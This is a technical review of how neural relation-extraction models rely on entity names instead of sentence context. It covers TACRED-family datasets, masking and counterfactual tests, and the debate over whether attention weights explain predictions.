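# Measuring and reducing reliance on entity names in neural relation extraction

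## Relation extraction and what an entity's name tells a model

Relation extraction is the task of deciding which relation from a fixed list, if any, a sentence states between two marked entities. In "Bill was born in Seattle", with Bill as the subject (or head) and Seattle as the object (or tail), the relation is city_of_birth. "Bill flew over Seattle" states no relation on the list, so the label is no_relation. Engineers use relation extraction to fill knowledge graphs, the databases of facts about people, companies and places that support search engines and question answering.

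The words that name the two entities are the entity mentions, and the rest of the sentence is the context. A person would identify the relation mainly from the context, but a neural model can often predict it from two familiar names alone. The prediction is frequently right, but it is wrong when the sentence expresses a different relation between the same pair. Entity bias is the usual term for a model's tendency to predict a relation from the names regardless of the context.

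### How a typical classifier works

The standard design starts from a pretrained language model such as BERT, a 2018 transformer network that turns each token (a word or a piece of one) into a vector. The input must also indicate which two entities the question is about. *Matching the Blanks* (Baldini Soares, FitzGerald and colleagues, 2019) compared several ways of doing this. The method that performed best puts a special token before and after each mention, runs the marked sentence through BERT, and joins the final vectors at the two opening markers end to end to represent the relation.

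A small classifier then turns that representation into probabilities. Zhou and Chen (2021), in *An Improved Baseline for Sentence-level Relation Extraction*, write it as

z = ReLU(W · [h_subj, h_obj])

P(r) = exp(w_r · z + b_r) / Σ exp(w_r′ · z + b_r′)

Here h_subj and h_obj are the two entity vectors; W, w and b are learned weights; and ReLU sets negative values to zero. The sum runs over every label r′, including no_relation. This last step, the softmax, turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to one. The model outputs the label with the highest probability.

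Marking the pair greatly improves the score. On the development set of TACRED, the most used dataset in this field, Baldini Soares and colleagues got an F1 score (explained below) of 23.4 when they left the pair unmarked and predicted the relation from a single vector for the whole sentence. Adding markers raised the score to 65.7, and predicting from the vectors at the opening markers instead raised it to 70.1.

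The model therefore predicts the relation from the vectors at the entity positions, but these vectors can encode context as well as names. In a transformer, every layer recomputes each token's vector as a weighted sum over all the tokens, so by the last layer the vector at Bill's marker can carry information about "was born in" as well as "Bill". The marker starts from the same embedding whatever name follows it, so information about the name has to reach it through these weighted sums, just as the context does. The architecture allows a model to rely on either, and the training data largely determines which it uses.

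### What a mention supplies

*Should We Rely on Entity Mentions for Relation Extraction?* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) gives the example "Mary gave birth to Jerry." If other people's names replace Mary and Jerry, the relation is still one of parent and child, because "gave birth to" establishes it. A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the dataset but does not make the label true. If Switzerland appears in a model's training data mostly as somebody's country of residence, the name becomes a shortcut, and the model may predict residence for a sentence that does not mention it.

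An entity mention gives a model the entity's position, its type, its surface form and access to whatever the model has learned about that entity. These need separate treatment because not all of them are shortcuts.

The positions of the two marked entities are always fair evidence, since the task cannot be posed without them. Rosenman, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Exposing Shallow Heuristics of Relation Extraction Models with Challenge Data*, give the sentence "Ed was born in 1561, the son of John". The relation is date of birth if Ed and 1561 are marked, but there is no relation if John and 1561 are marked.

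An entity's type is its class, such as person, organization or city. Types help rule out relations, since a person, for example, cannot have a subsidiary. Stoica, Platanios and Poczos (2021) explain in *Re-TACRED* that TACRED ties every relation to particular types. The subject is always a person or an organization, the object has one of 17 types, and only 27 combinations occur. Some combinations allow only one relation. For example, per:religion is the only TACRED relation that links a person to a religion, so a model can score well by predicting it whenever the two types appear together. This shortcut can cause errors whatever the particular names are. Rosenman and colleagues ran a classifier over 21,284 Wikipedia sentences that contained the names of a person and a religion. It predicted per:religion for 38% of them, and in a sample of 100 of those predictions, 42 were wrong.

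An entity's surface form, the string of letters itself, is sometimes the best evidence of a relation. Peng, Gao and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Context or Names?*, cite a news sentence about a boy whom one source identified as Ruben and the Dutch media as Ruben van Assouw. The label is per:alternate_names, and the shared first name helps to show it. A model given only the types of the two mentions predicted no_relation. This example also shows a limit of the Mary and Jerry test, since replacing only one of the two names would remove part of the evidence. But a model in the same study that was given the names wrongly predicted state of residence for "she was born in Washington state". In the training data, Washington had appeared only with that relation. Bank of America had appeared only under no_relation, and the model likewise missed that it had acquired Countrywide Financial.

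Stored knowledge is the hardest of the four to judge. A model may get it from pretraining or from an external knowledge graph. It is fair evidence when it helps the model interpret the words in the sentence. For example, knowing that Iraq is a country helps the model choose between country of residence and state of residence. It is a shortcut when the model uses it to predict a relation that the sentence does not express. For example, Elon Musk founded SpaceX, but a sentence about him answering reporters' questions at a SpaceX press conference does not express that relation.

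Some dataset labels depend on facts that the text does not state. TACRED originally distinguished an organization that belongs to another by choice from one that another owns, as Microsoft owns LinkedIn. Stoica and colleagues found several cases where choosing the right label required an internet search. On those examples, a model that answers from memory gets credit for a relation that a careful reader could not have extracted from the text.

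### The datasets, the scores and two models

Zhang, Zhong and colleagues introduced the TACRED dataset in *Position-aware Attention and Supervised Data Improve Slot Filling* (2017). Crowd workers labelled its sentences, which come from a yearly evaluation of systems that build knowledge bases. The dataset has 119,474 examples in the 2017 paper, but later work uses 106,264.

Two teams have since corrected the labels. For *TACRED Revisited*, Alt, Gabryszak and Hennig (2020) had trained linguists check the development and test examples that at least half of 49 models got wrong, along with a control group of easy ones. About half of the hard examples needed a new label. The models' average F1 rose from 62.1 to 70.1 on the corrected test set. This version, known as TACREV, keeps the original training set. For Re-TACRED, Stoica and colleagues relabelled all three parts, redefined some relations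 and dropped sentences with unclear entity boundaries. Their labels differ from the old ones in 23.9% of sentences, and three quarters of those changes replaced no_relation with a relation.

The older *SemEval-2010 Task 8* (Hendrickx, Kim and colleagues, 2019) describes nine relations such as cause and effect, each with a direction, plus a class called Other. It accepts only common nouns as arguments, such as "apples" and "basket", so we can learn little from it about how models use names. In some of its examples, though, the context alone determines the relation. Apples that "were already put in the basket" are its content, whereas apples that "were quickly put in the basket" are moving to a destination.

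Wiki80 has 56,000 human-labelled examples and 80 relations, according to *Knowledge-Enhanced Relation Extraction Dataset* (2022), but no class for unrelated pairs. This is a limitation here because Wiki80 can't test whether a model recognises when a sentence doesn't connect two names that usually go together.

| Dataset | Examples | Relations | Share with no listed relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| TACRED | 106,264 | 41 | 79.5% |
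| TACREV | 106,264 | 41 | 80.9% in the training set, as in TACRED |
| Re-TACRED | 91,467 | 39 | 63.2% |
| SemEval-2010 Task 8 | 10,717 | 9, each with a direction | 17.4% (Other) |
| Wiki80 | 56,000 | 80 | none |

Accuracy is misleading when so many pairs are unrelated. A model that always predicted no_relation would be right on 12,184 of TACRED's 15,509 test examples, or 78.6%. Researchers therefore report F1, the harmonic mean of precision P and recall R, or 2PR / (P + R). Precision is the share of the model's predicted relations that are correct, and recall is the share of the true relations that the model finds. Correct no_relation predictions don't count toward either, so a model that always predicted no_relation would have an F1 of zero.

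Micro-F1 pools all examples before computing precision and recall, so frequent relations dominate the score. Macro-F1 computes a score for each relation and averages them, so rare relations count as much as common ones. For this reason, Wang and colleagues prefer macro-F1 for studying bias.

Two models recur in this literature. LUKE (Yamada, Asai and colleagues, 2020) is a transformer that treats Wikipedia entities as tokens alongside words and learns a vector for each of the 500,000 most frequent entities. Zhou and Chen's classifier, which later papers call IRE, writes each entity's type into the sentence next to its name and feeds the sentence to RoBERTa, a successor of BERT. On TACRED, LUKE reaches a micro-F1 of 72.7 and IRE 74.6. Their macro-F1 scores in the 2022 comparison by Wang and colleagues are 58.8 and 63.1, so both do much worse on some of the rarer relations. Both models are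 fine-tuned encoders, from 2020 and 2021, and their scores are now out of date.

### How shortcuts got into TACRED

The TACRED test set has few distinct subject names. In *How Fragile is Relation Extraction under Entity Replacements?*, Wang, Hooi and colleagues (2023) counted 420 across its 15,509 examples, an average of 37 examples per name. The company ShopperTrak is the subject of 270 examples.

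How Zhang and colleagues gathered the data probably explains most of this. Each year's evaluation had 100 query entities (people or organizations), and the team collected sentences that contained one of them. The test set comes only from the 2014 queries.

Repetition in the test set lets a few names strongly affect the score, but it does not by itself prove that models memorize. The training sentences come from the queries of 2009 to 2012, so ShopperTrak could appear in 270 test examples without ever having appeared in training. Still, most test examples do contain an entity from the training data. When Zhou and Chen removed them, 4,599 were left, fewer than a third.

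One of the ShopperTrak sentences gives the company's estimate of how far a blizzard had cut shopping traffic in the U.S. IRE predicted country_of_headquarters, although the sentence states no relation between the company and the country. Wang and colleagues report that IRE made the same prediction when it saw only the two mentions. They found the same pattern in a sentence about a woman called Bibi who refused demands to convert to Islam, where IRE predicted religion. In both cases the model overrode the context, but this does not show that the *names* caused the errors. A person and a religion have only one possible relation in TACRED, so the types alone would have produced the second error.

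Some entity annotations are also wrong. Wang and colleagues re-annotated the entities with a BERT-based tagger, checked the disagreements by hand, and found wrong entity boundaries or types in more than 10% of test examples. Stoica and colleagues estimated the rate of type errors alone at about 5%, from a sample of 1,000. Type errors also led to wrong relation labels, because crowd workers were shown only the relations that fit the given types. For example, they couldn't choose the right relation for "Thomas More Law Center" because it was labeled as a person.

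The choice of which pairs to label also caused problems. Annotators labeled more than one pair in only 17.2% of TACRED's sentences, and only 3.46% of the sentences contain two different labels. Models are therefore rarely trained on a sentence that gives a birth date for one person but not for another person it mentions. Rosenman and colleagues argue that this teaches models to check only that the relation occurs somewhere in the sentence and that the types fit. They built a challenge set of 10,844 examples from Wikipedia sentences with several candidate pairs. A classifier based on SpanBERT, a variant of BERT, was right on 89.7% of the pairs for which the relation held and 42.5% of those for which it did not. This gap is somewhat inflated because they had used a SpanBERT classifier to find the suspicious sentences. Three other models showed smaller gaps in the same direction.

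Zhou and Chen also offer a simpler hypothesis, that some crowd workers labelled the relation from the two entities without reading the whole sentence. Their indirect evidence is that adding types to the markers improved results by 3.1 to 3.9 points on TACRED but by less than one point on Re-TACRED. One would expect this difference if the original TACRED labels were biased towards the relations the entities suggest, but the restricted choice of labels could have had much the same effect.

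### The worry from 2017 to 2020

Concern about entity names dates back to the 2017 TACRED paper, in which Zhang and colleagues replaced each mention with a placeholder giving its role and type, a step known as entity masking. They did this to tell the model the entity types and to keep it from overfitting to specific entities. A 2018 follow-up model and SpanBERT kept the practice. According to Zhou and Chen, the papers on those two models also explicitly reported that a model could score well given only the two names.

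*Matching the Blanks* (2019) hid entity names for a related reason. It pretrained BERT to give similar vectors to sentences about the same pair of entities. With the names visible, the model could have done this by recognizing the pair, without learning anything about relations, so the paper replaced many of the mentions with a blank.

Researchers began studying this concern in its own right in 2020. In April, Alt and colleagues sorted 1,017 errors on the checked test examples by cause. In 52 of them, or 5%, the models seemed to ignore the context and rely on the entity types. This count doesn't include cases where relying on types produced a correct answer. In October, Peng and colleagues compared names with context directly and concluded that models use both, and that the information they take from a mention is mostly its type.

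LUKE, a model designed to encode more information about entities, appeared in the same month and set a new best score on TACRED. Zhou and Chen later pointed out that if models should ignore entity names, it makes little sense to expect knowledge graphs to improve them. This is a fair objection to hiding names altogether, but it does not justify a model that cannot label Washington as someone's birthplace because its training data only listed it as a place of residence.

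## Tests that remove the names or the sentence

One way to measure how much a model depends on names is to remove either the names or everything else and see how far its score falls. In their 2020 comparison of names and context, Peng and colleagues did this by giving three models five versions of every TACRED sentence. The table shows the five versions of "Bill was born in Seattle" and gives the micro-F1 on the whole test set.

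| Version | What the model receives | CNN | BERT | MTB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context with mentions | Bill was born in Seattle | 54.7 | 68.3 | 69.1 |
| Context with types | PERSON was born in CITY | 59.1 | 68.6 | 69.6 |
| Only context | SUBJECT was born in OBJECT | 44.1 | 57.0 | 58.1 |
| Only mentions | Bill, Seattle | 43.4 | 46.6 | 43.3 |
| Only types | PERSON, CITY | 29.5 | 27.7 | 30.4 |

The words in capitals stand for placeholder tokens. A mention of several words gets a single placeholder, which hides the mention's length. The CNN, or convolutional neural network, is an older design that detects patterns in short runs of words. BERT is the classifier with entity markers described earlier, and MTB is a version of it that the team pretrained with the *Matching the Blanks* method.

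BERT lost 11.3 points when bare placeholders replaced the names. When the placeholders also gave the types, its score was slightly higher than with the names. This is the main evidence that a model takes mostly type information from a mention. The individual predictions also support this. The model with types was right on 95.7% of the examples that the model with names got right, and it repeated 68.1% of that model's errors. The 95.7% is weaker evidence if it includes the many no_relation examples, because two models would agree on most of those whatever they had learned about names.

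In the bottom rows, where BERT had no context, it scored 18.9 points higher with names than with types, so names carry information about TACRED's labels beyond the type. With context, this extra information did not raise the score. The context may already supply it, or names may help in some sentences and mislead in others, as in the earlier examples of Ruben van Assouw and Washington, so that the two effects cancel out. A single F1 score cannot separate these explanations, but the errors that the two models do not share suggest that some cancelling occurs.

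The CNN, by contrast, did about as well with only mentions as with only context, and it scored 4.4 points lower with names than with types. Peng and colleagues attribute this to its limited ability to encode context, which makes it overfit the names. The CNN also received a named-entity tag for each word, so it probably had type information in both settings, and the names themselves would then account for the 4.4-point drop.

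How much names matter also depends on the amount of training data. With 1% of TACRED's training set, or 703 examples, BERT scored 22.0 from mentions alone, 16.7 from context alone and 21.1 from the full sentence. With 10%, the mention-only and context-only scores were almost equal, at 43.3 and 44.6. Using the full training set instead of 10% added 12.4 points to the context-only score but only 3.3 to the mention-only score. BERT seems to learn to use names and types from relatively few examples, and to need many more to learn how sentences express relations. If so, a model trained on a small specialised dataset is more likely to rely on names.

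A high score from mentions alone does not always indicate entity bias, though. On SemEval-2010 Task 8, BERT scored 67.7 from the two mentions alone, but these are common nouns, whose meanings suggest how the things might be related. On ChemProt, a dataset of relations between chemicals and proteins, hiding the names lowered BERT's score by only 1.5 points, from 79.2 to 77.7.

Names also transfer poorly to new subject matter. Peng and colleagues tested BERT on FewRel, where a model is given one example of each of five relations and has to match a new sentence to one of them, so guessing would be right 20% of the time. With only the entity mentions, BERT's accuracy fell from 70.1% on Wikipedia sentences to 31.6% on biomedical ones. With only the context, it fell less, from 86.6% to 68.3%.

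### What the model loses along with the names

Peng and colleagues also looked at why BERT does so much worse from context alone. They took the examples that the context-only model got wrong and the full-sentence model got right, sampled a tenth of them, discarded those with incorrect labels, and sorted the rest by hand.

In 42% of the context-only model's errors, the sentence had a clear pattern that the model missed. One sentence describes Jacinto Suarez as a "Nicaraguan deputy to the Central American Parliament", which makes him a member of that body, but the model predicted no_relation. In another 31%, a person could not have identified the relation without the names. For example, the label for "the leader of the Baptist group, Laura Silsby" is her religion. The remaining 27% became ambiguous once the names were hidden. A sentence about a woman's transfer to Camp Hope, Iraq, gives her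 country of residence, but with "Iraq" hidden the model predicted a state or province of residence.

In 58% of these errors, hiding the names removed evidence that a careful reader would need, so the 11.3-point drop is a poor measure of bias.

The other 42% are harder to interpret. Peng and colleagues suggest that the full-sentence model may get these examples right through shallow cues in the names, because BERT apparently fails to understand the pattern. That may be true of some of them, but the context-only model was given neither the names nor the types, and "deputy to" is less informative when the next word could refer to a person, a place or an organization. Checking whether the context-with-types model got the same sentences right would have helped settle this. Its overall score of 68.6 suggests that it got many of them right, in which case the full-sentence model may have needed only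 the types.

### Training on part of the input and testing on part of it

Hiding part of the input measures different things depending on whether a researcher does it during training or only at test time. If a new model is trained on pairs of names with no sentences, its score measures how much the names reveal about the labels in that dataset. When the researcher trains a model on whole sentences and hides the context only at test time, the score measures how well that particular model can predict the labels from the names alone.

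Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, explain why neither test shows what a normal model does with a normal input. A model trained on part of the input is different from the one people use. Testing a model trained on the full input avoids that problem, but a partial input is unlike its training data, so the model may fail because the input is unfamiliar rather than because information is missing.

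Peng and colleagues almost certainly trained a separate model for each version, although they don't state this outright. The type placeholders are new tokens, and a model that had never seen them in training could hardly have scored 68.6 with them. Their table therefore measures what BERT *can* learn from TACRED's names and from its contexts. Their conclusion that relation extraction models "heavily rely on" mentions goes further, because a model that sees both names and context may use the names less than a model that sees only names.

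In *On Robustness and Bias Analysis of BERT-based Relation Extraction*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned BERT on normal TACRED sentences, then hid either the names or the context at test time. The model scored 42.9 with only the names and 36.6 with only the context, so they concluded that names contributed more than context.

Another result in the same paper undermines this conclusion. When Li and colleagues masked half of the entities during training, the context-only score rose from 36.6 to 55.8, well above the name-only score, while the score on normal sentences stayed about the same. The context-only score rose because the model had learned to handle the placeholders, since the test contexts were no more informative than before. The same reversal occurred on Wiki80, where the context-only score rose from 52.4 to 73.5 and the name-only score stayed near 65.

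*More Data, More Relations, More Context and More Openness* (Han, Gao and colleagues, 2020), an earlier review, reports the same kind of comparison. Its context-only score on TACRED is close to the one Li and colleagues got after training with masks, so Han, Gao and colleagues probably trained on the reduced inputs too.

| BERT on TACRED | Trained on the reduced input? | Full sentence | Only context | Only names |
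|---|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues | Probably | 66.6 | 55.4 | 41.2 |
| Peng and colleagues | Almost certainly | 68.3 | 57.0 | 46.6 |
| Li and colleagues, normal training | No | 67.5 | 36.6 | 42.9 |
| Li and colleagues, half the entities masked | Only for hidden names | 67.9 | 55.8 | 42.9 |

In the last column, BERT trained only on whole sentences scored 42.9 from names alone, about the same as the models that were probably trained only on names. The setups differ somewhat, so the comparison is rough. Still, it suggests that ordinary training teaches a model most of the associations between names (or their types) and relations, even when the model could learn from the context. It doesn't show whether the model uses those associations when it reads a full sentence.

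Even on a single dataset, whether names or context give higher accuracy can depend on the classifier. On Wiki80, Han and colleagues got an accuracy of 76.3% from names and 73.4% from context. Peng and colleagues used a classifier that was better on full sentences (91.3% against 86.1%), and got 78.1% from names and 81.0% from context. Wiki80 also favours names because it has no unrelated pairs.

Later work has sometimes dropped these qualifications. *The Lifecycle of "Facts"* (2022), a survey of social bias in knowledge graphs, cites the experiment by Li and colleagues as an indication that names gave the model more information about the relation than the context did. That conclusion holds only for a model that had never learned to read the placeholders.

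Unfamiliar placeholders may also explain some of the disagreement over whether types can stand in for names. Types could do so for Peng and colleagues' BERT. But Mensah, Kochkina and colleagues (2025), in *A Variational Approach for Mitigating Entity Bias in Relation Extraction*, found that masking the names lowered the scores of the large versions of LUKE and RoBERTa on TACRED by 7.5 and 8.8 points, respectively. The losses were between 2.5 and 4.7 points on a financial and a biomedical dataset. Mensah and colleagues say their placeholders give the type, so LUKE and RoBERTa should have had much the same information as BERT.

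Wang and colleagues' 2023 study of entity replacement reports much bigger losses. With types but no names, IRE fell from 74.6 to 60.9 and LUKE from 72.7 to 44.9. With neither names nor types, both models scored about 22, whereas Peng and colleagues' BERT, an older and weaker model, scored 57.0. IRE and LUKE probably scored so low because they had not learned to handle the placeholders, rather than because they understood context that much less well than BERT. They may never have trained on placeholders, or the training may have gone badly.

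Another possible explanation for the results of Mensah and colleagues is that larger encoders store more about particular entities from pretraining, and so lose more when the names are removed. The finding that a mention contributes little beyond its type is well supported for the base-size BERT of 2020, but it may not hold for larger encoders.

### The entity-only prediction

It is hard to tell from a test score which predictions depend on the names, so Wang and colleagues (2022) applied the test-time method to individual sentences. They start from a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects. It has three nodes: the input text X, the pair of entity mentions E, and the model's output Y. Arrows run from X to E, because the mentions come from the text, and from both X and E to Y.

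Masking the text would normally mask the names as well. To isolate the arrow from E to Y, Wang and colleagues therefore set X to a masked version x̄ but hold E at its original value e. The causal-inference notation for setting X this way is do(X = x̄). In practice, they mask every context token and leave the two entity mentions in place. The resulting output, Y(x̄, e), is the entity-only prediction. They also compute Y(x̄), the output with the names masked too, which shows the labels that the model favours regardless of input. Their proposed remedy, covered in a later section, subtracts both from the normal output.

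To measure reliance on names, they compare the entity-only prediction with the normal one. Let r̂ be the relation that the model predicts from the full sentence. Then

Hit@k = (number of instances where r̂ is among the k highest-scoring relations in Y(x̄, e)) / (number of instances)

Hit@1 is the share of instances where the model gives the same answer with and without the context. For IRE, Hit@1 was above 50% and Hit@2 was above 80%. Wang and colleagues infer that the model relies on entity bias in many instances.

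The result covers only the test instances for which IRE had predicted title, employee_of or origin. Three of TACRED's 41 relations cannot represent the dataset, especially when most of it is no_relation, yet the paper generalizes the result to "more than a half of the instances".

These relations are also easy to guess from entity types. For example, a person and a job title suggest the "title" relation, whoever the person is. IRE's type labels probably remained visible when Wang and colleagues masked the context, which would also make it easier to reach a high Hit@2.

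A more basic problem is that two predictions can agree without one causing the other. Suppose a model reads every sentence perfectly and guesses from the names only when it has no context. If the names suggest the correct relation in 60% of sentences, the model's Hit@1 will be 60%, even though the names never affect its predictions on full sentences. Hit@1 measures how often the names alone would be enough to produce the prediction, but not how often the prediction would change if the names suggested a different relation.

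### The figure of 70%

Wang and colleagues (2023) found that names act as shortcuts to the true relation in more than 70% of instances in TACRED, TACREV and Re-TACRED. This figure differs from Hit@1 because it counts instances where LUKE's entity-only prediction matches the correct label, whatever LUKE predicts from the full sentence.

So it matters whether the count includes examples labeled no_relation, which make up 78.6% of TACRED's test set. If it does, a model that predicted no_relation whenever it saw no context would exceed 70% without using the names. The study plots its ratios for each relation but does not report whether the overall figure includes no_relation.

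If the count leaves those examples out, the claim is much stronger, because LUKE would recover over 70% of the stated relations from names alone. This is possible, but its precision would be low. Peng and colleagues' BERT had an F1 of 46.6 from names, and at a recall of 70%, that F1 implies a precision of about 35%. Such a model would predict relations freely when it had no context, and roughly two out of three of those predictions would be wrong.

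The inclusion of Re-TACRED slightly strengthens the case for a real effect. Only 63.2% of that dataset is no_relation, so the fallback answer alone would probably not reach 70% there. But the names or types might need to add only a few points to reach that figure. Without a separate figure for the examples that do state a relation, the 70% is weak evidence about names.

### Sentences where the names give the wrong answer

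Tests are more informative when the names in a sentence suggest one relation and the context suggests another, because a model's prediction can't match both. *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (Srikanth and Rudinger, 2022) builds such a test for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) makes another (the hypothesis) true, false or neither. Models that see only the hypothesis do surprisingly well. On the SNLI dataset, a RoBERTa model got 70% right from the hypothesis alone and 91% from both sentences.

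Srikanth and Rudinger chose examples that a simple model could answer, either from the hypothesis alone or from the individual words regardless of their order. They then rewrote the premise so that the correct answer changed. For example, they changed the setting of a premise about a girl riding an ox from a green field to the Sahara, which made the hypothesis that she is riding in a desert true instead of false. They made 600 such examples from two datasets, using a related kind of edit for the second. A model that relied on the unchanged part would keep giving its old answer. RoBERTa, with no extra training, was right on 75% to 90% of the edited examples for seven of the eight kinds of label change. For the eighth, neutral examples that had become true, it was right on 42%.

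They conclude that a strong score on part of the input is a warning that a model might ignore the rest. A further test is needed to find out whether it does.

For relation extraction, Li and colleagues and Wang and colleagues (2022) each built a test set that allows a similar check, although neither team used it to make this argument. Li and colleagues kept only the examples that BERT got wrong when it saw just the names, so a model that always gave its entity-only prediction would score zero. When BERT read the full sentences, it scored 57.4 on the TACRED subset, compared with 67.5 on the whole test set. On the Wiki80 subset it scored 67.0, compared with 86.2 on the whole test set.

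Wang and colleagues similarly kept the examples where the relation that the names suggest differs from the correct label. These are the macro-F1 scores before and after filtering:

| Model | TACRED, all | TACRED, filtered | Re-TACRED, all | Re-TACRED, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LUKE | 58.8 | 51.9 | 80.2 | 65.3 |
| IRE | 63.1 | 56.4 | 81.5 | 68.1 |

The encoders of 2020 and 2021 got most of their usual score on examples where the names alone would have led them to the wrong answer, so it is unlikely that they mostly ignored the sentence.

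The drops of 7 to 19 points are consistent with real bias but don't measure it cleanly. The filter removes the easy examples, where names and context agree, so even an unbiased model's score would probably fall somewhat. It also keeps examples where the entity-only prediction was no_relation but the sentence states a relation. In those examples, the names are uninformative rather than misleading. A stricter test would keep only examples where the entity-only model predicts a specific wrong relation with high confidence.

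Elazar and colleagues avoid blanked-out inputs by keeping one part of the input and replacing the other with the corresponding part of a randomly chosen example. In natural language inference, a hypothesis paired with a random premise should almost always be neutral, so they take the cases where the model originally gave a different answer and count how often its answer changes. They checked 50 of these new pairs by hand for each of ten datasets, and the expected change of label was correct in 92% to 100% of them. Across language inference, paraphrase detection, reading comprehension and questions about images, they found that models do not always rely on a cue that the dataset contains.

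They did not test relation extraction, and the method would need a change there. If Bill and Seattle replaced the person and city in another sentence, the new sentence would usually state the same relation as the old one, so the right answer would be that relation rather than no_relation. Swapping contexts between examples is then the same as swapping names, and it gives the model a complete sentence to read.

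## Attention weights and saliency scores

A researcher can also leave the sentence unchanged and examine the model for signs of which words it used. Attention weights are the easiest to obtain, because a transformer already computes them. Saliency scores, which estimate how much each input word affects the output, take a little more computation.

Attention weights are the weights in the sums that update each token's vector from layer to layer. The weight that token i gives to token j is

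a_ij = exp(q_i · k_j / √d) / Σ_m exp(q_i · k_m / √d)

Here q_i and k_j are vectors of length d that the layer computes from the two tokens, and the sum runs over every token m. The weights from each token add up to 1.

To measure attention to names, let E be the set of entity words and n the number of words in the sentence. Then

attention share = Σ a_ij over all j in E

attention ratio = attention share / (|E| / n)

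The division corrects for name length, since long names would receive a lot of attention even if the model spread it evenly. A ratio of 1 means that entity words receive their even share.

The sentence "Bill was born in Seattle while his parents lived there" has ten words, two of them entity words. If "Bill" and "Seattle" each get 0.15 of the attention, "born" gets 0.30, and the other seven words share the remaining 0.40, then the names get 0.30 of the attention and make up 0.20 of the sentence. The ratio of these two shares is 1.5. For "born" alone, it is 3.

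Besides these ten words, BERT receives four entity markers, a classification token at the start and a separator token at the end. Many classifiers use the classification token's final vector to represent the whole sentence. Suppose the separator gets 0.50, the four markers together get 0.20, the classification token gets 0.05, and the ten words divide the remaining 0.25 in the same proportions as before.

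| Tokens counted | Markers count as | Attention share | Share of tokens | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The ten words | left out | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1.5 |
| Words and markers | entity words | 0.61 | 0.43 | 1.4 |
| Words and markers | context | 0.17 | 0.14 | 1.2 |
| All 16 tokens | entity words | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.7 |
| All 16 tokens | context | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.6 |

The same weights can therefore show the names getting 50% more than their even share or 40% less. No way of treating the markers is obviously right, since their vectors come to carry both the name and the context. Reporting the markers' weights separately seems safest.

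The ratio also depends on the layer, the head and the token that attention comes from. The base-size BERT has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, and every head has its own weights, so there are 144 ratios for each such token. The classifier that Baldini Soares and colleagues preferred uses the vectors at the two opening markers, so attention from the classification token in the last layer has no effect on the prediction.

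### Why raw attention misleads

The large weight on the separator in the example is realistic. Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues (2019), in *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT*, fine-tuned BERT on seven language-understanding tasks, none of them relation extraction. In the last layer, the classification token attended most to the separator on four tasks and to punctuation on the other three. Some heads gave more attention to nouns or negation words after fine-tuning, but the amounts were negligible compared with the attention to the classification and separator tokens.

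A head whose pattern looks meaningful may also be unimportant. Kovaleva and colleagues found two heads, out of 144, that tended to link a word to its semantic partners, such as "agitated" to the person who was becoming agitated. Disabling either head, by making it spread its attention evenly, did not lower accuracy on any task. Disabling some of the other heads individually raised accuracy by up to 1.2 points. A researcher looking for a head that attends to names would probably find one, but that head might contribute nothing to the prediction.

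Attention weights are also hard to interpret because the layers mix the tokens' vectors. By a late layer, the vector at "born" may contain much of the information from "Seattle", so a prediction can depend entirely on the names even if they receive little attention in that layer.

The weights are also only part of the calculation, because the layer multiplies each one by a vector computed from the token. The survey *Is Attention Explanation?* (Bibal, Cardon and colleagues, 2022) describes theoretical work that splits a transformer's raw attention weights into a part that affects the output and a part that does not.

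### The dispute over attention as explanation

*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) tested an assumption made in many earlier papers, that attention weights indicate why a model made a prediction. The experiments mainly used an older design, a recurrent network with one attention layer on top, for text classification, question answering and language inference.

Jain and Wallace first ranked the words of each text by attention and by gradient (explained below), then compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and near 0 for unrelated ones. The average τ ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 across datasets and classes. They then changed the attention weights and kept the rest of the model fixed. In one negative film review, the original weights emphasised "waste". They found other weights that emphasised "was" and left the model's output at 0.01, where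 0 means negative. They argued that the two words could not both be responsible for the prediction, so highlighting either would be misleading.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the comparison of rankings but objected to the second experiment. Jain and Wallace had replaced the attention weights separately for each text, although the model had learned those weights together with its other parameters. The experiment therefore did not show that any trained model would produce the alternative weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention offers one explanation, and that the existence of another does not refute it.

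Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore trained whole models to imitate the original predictions while attending to different words. The new models matched the originals' F1 scores with very different attention weights, but these weights were usually less informative. To test this, the researchers used the weights to guide a simple network that scored each word without seeing its neighbours. In detecting diabetes from hospital notes, the original weights gave an F1 of 0.753, the new weights gave 0.503, and equal weights gave 0.404. On film reviews, the new weights did worse than equal ones.

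On some of the datasets, attention was hardly necessary. A model with fixed, equal weights scored 0.960 on classifying news articles, compared with 0.964 for one with learned attention. In such cases, scrambling the weights can't reveal much about whether attention explains the model's predictions.

The two sides partly meant different things by "explanation". A *faithful* explanation reflects how the model reached its prediction, while a *plausible* one convinces a person. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that their results don't count against plausible explanations but should make anyone who wants the one faithful explanation cautious.

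Measuring entity bias requires faithful explanations. A plausible explanation of a model's prediction for "Bill was born in Seattle" would highlight "born", because a person would rely on that word, and it would reassure readers even if the model had predicted the relation from the names.

Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, argue that developers who want to know which input words mattered for a prediction should use saliency methods rather than attention. Saliency methods usually follow the whole calculation from input to output, whereas attention weights describe one step of it. I find no good objection to this argument in the case of names, though attention may still be useful for studying how information moves between a name and its marker.

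### Attention in relation extraction

Most findings about attention in relation extraction come from visualizations of single sentences. In *Investigation of BERT Model on Biomedical Relation Extraction*, Su and Vijay-Shanker (2020) went somewhat further by adding an attention layer on top of BioBERT, a version of BERT pretrained on biomedical text. The layer gives each token one weight, so there is no need to choose among the model's 144 attention heads. Adding the layer raised F1 by 1.1 to 2.3 points on three datasets of interactions between proteins, drugs and other chemicals.

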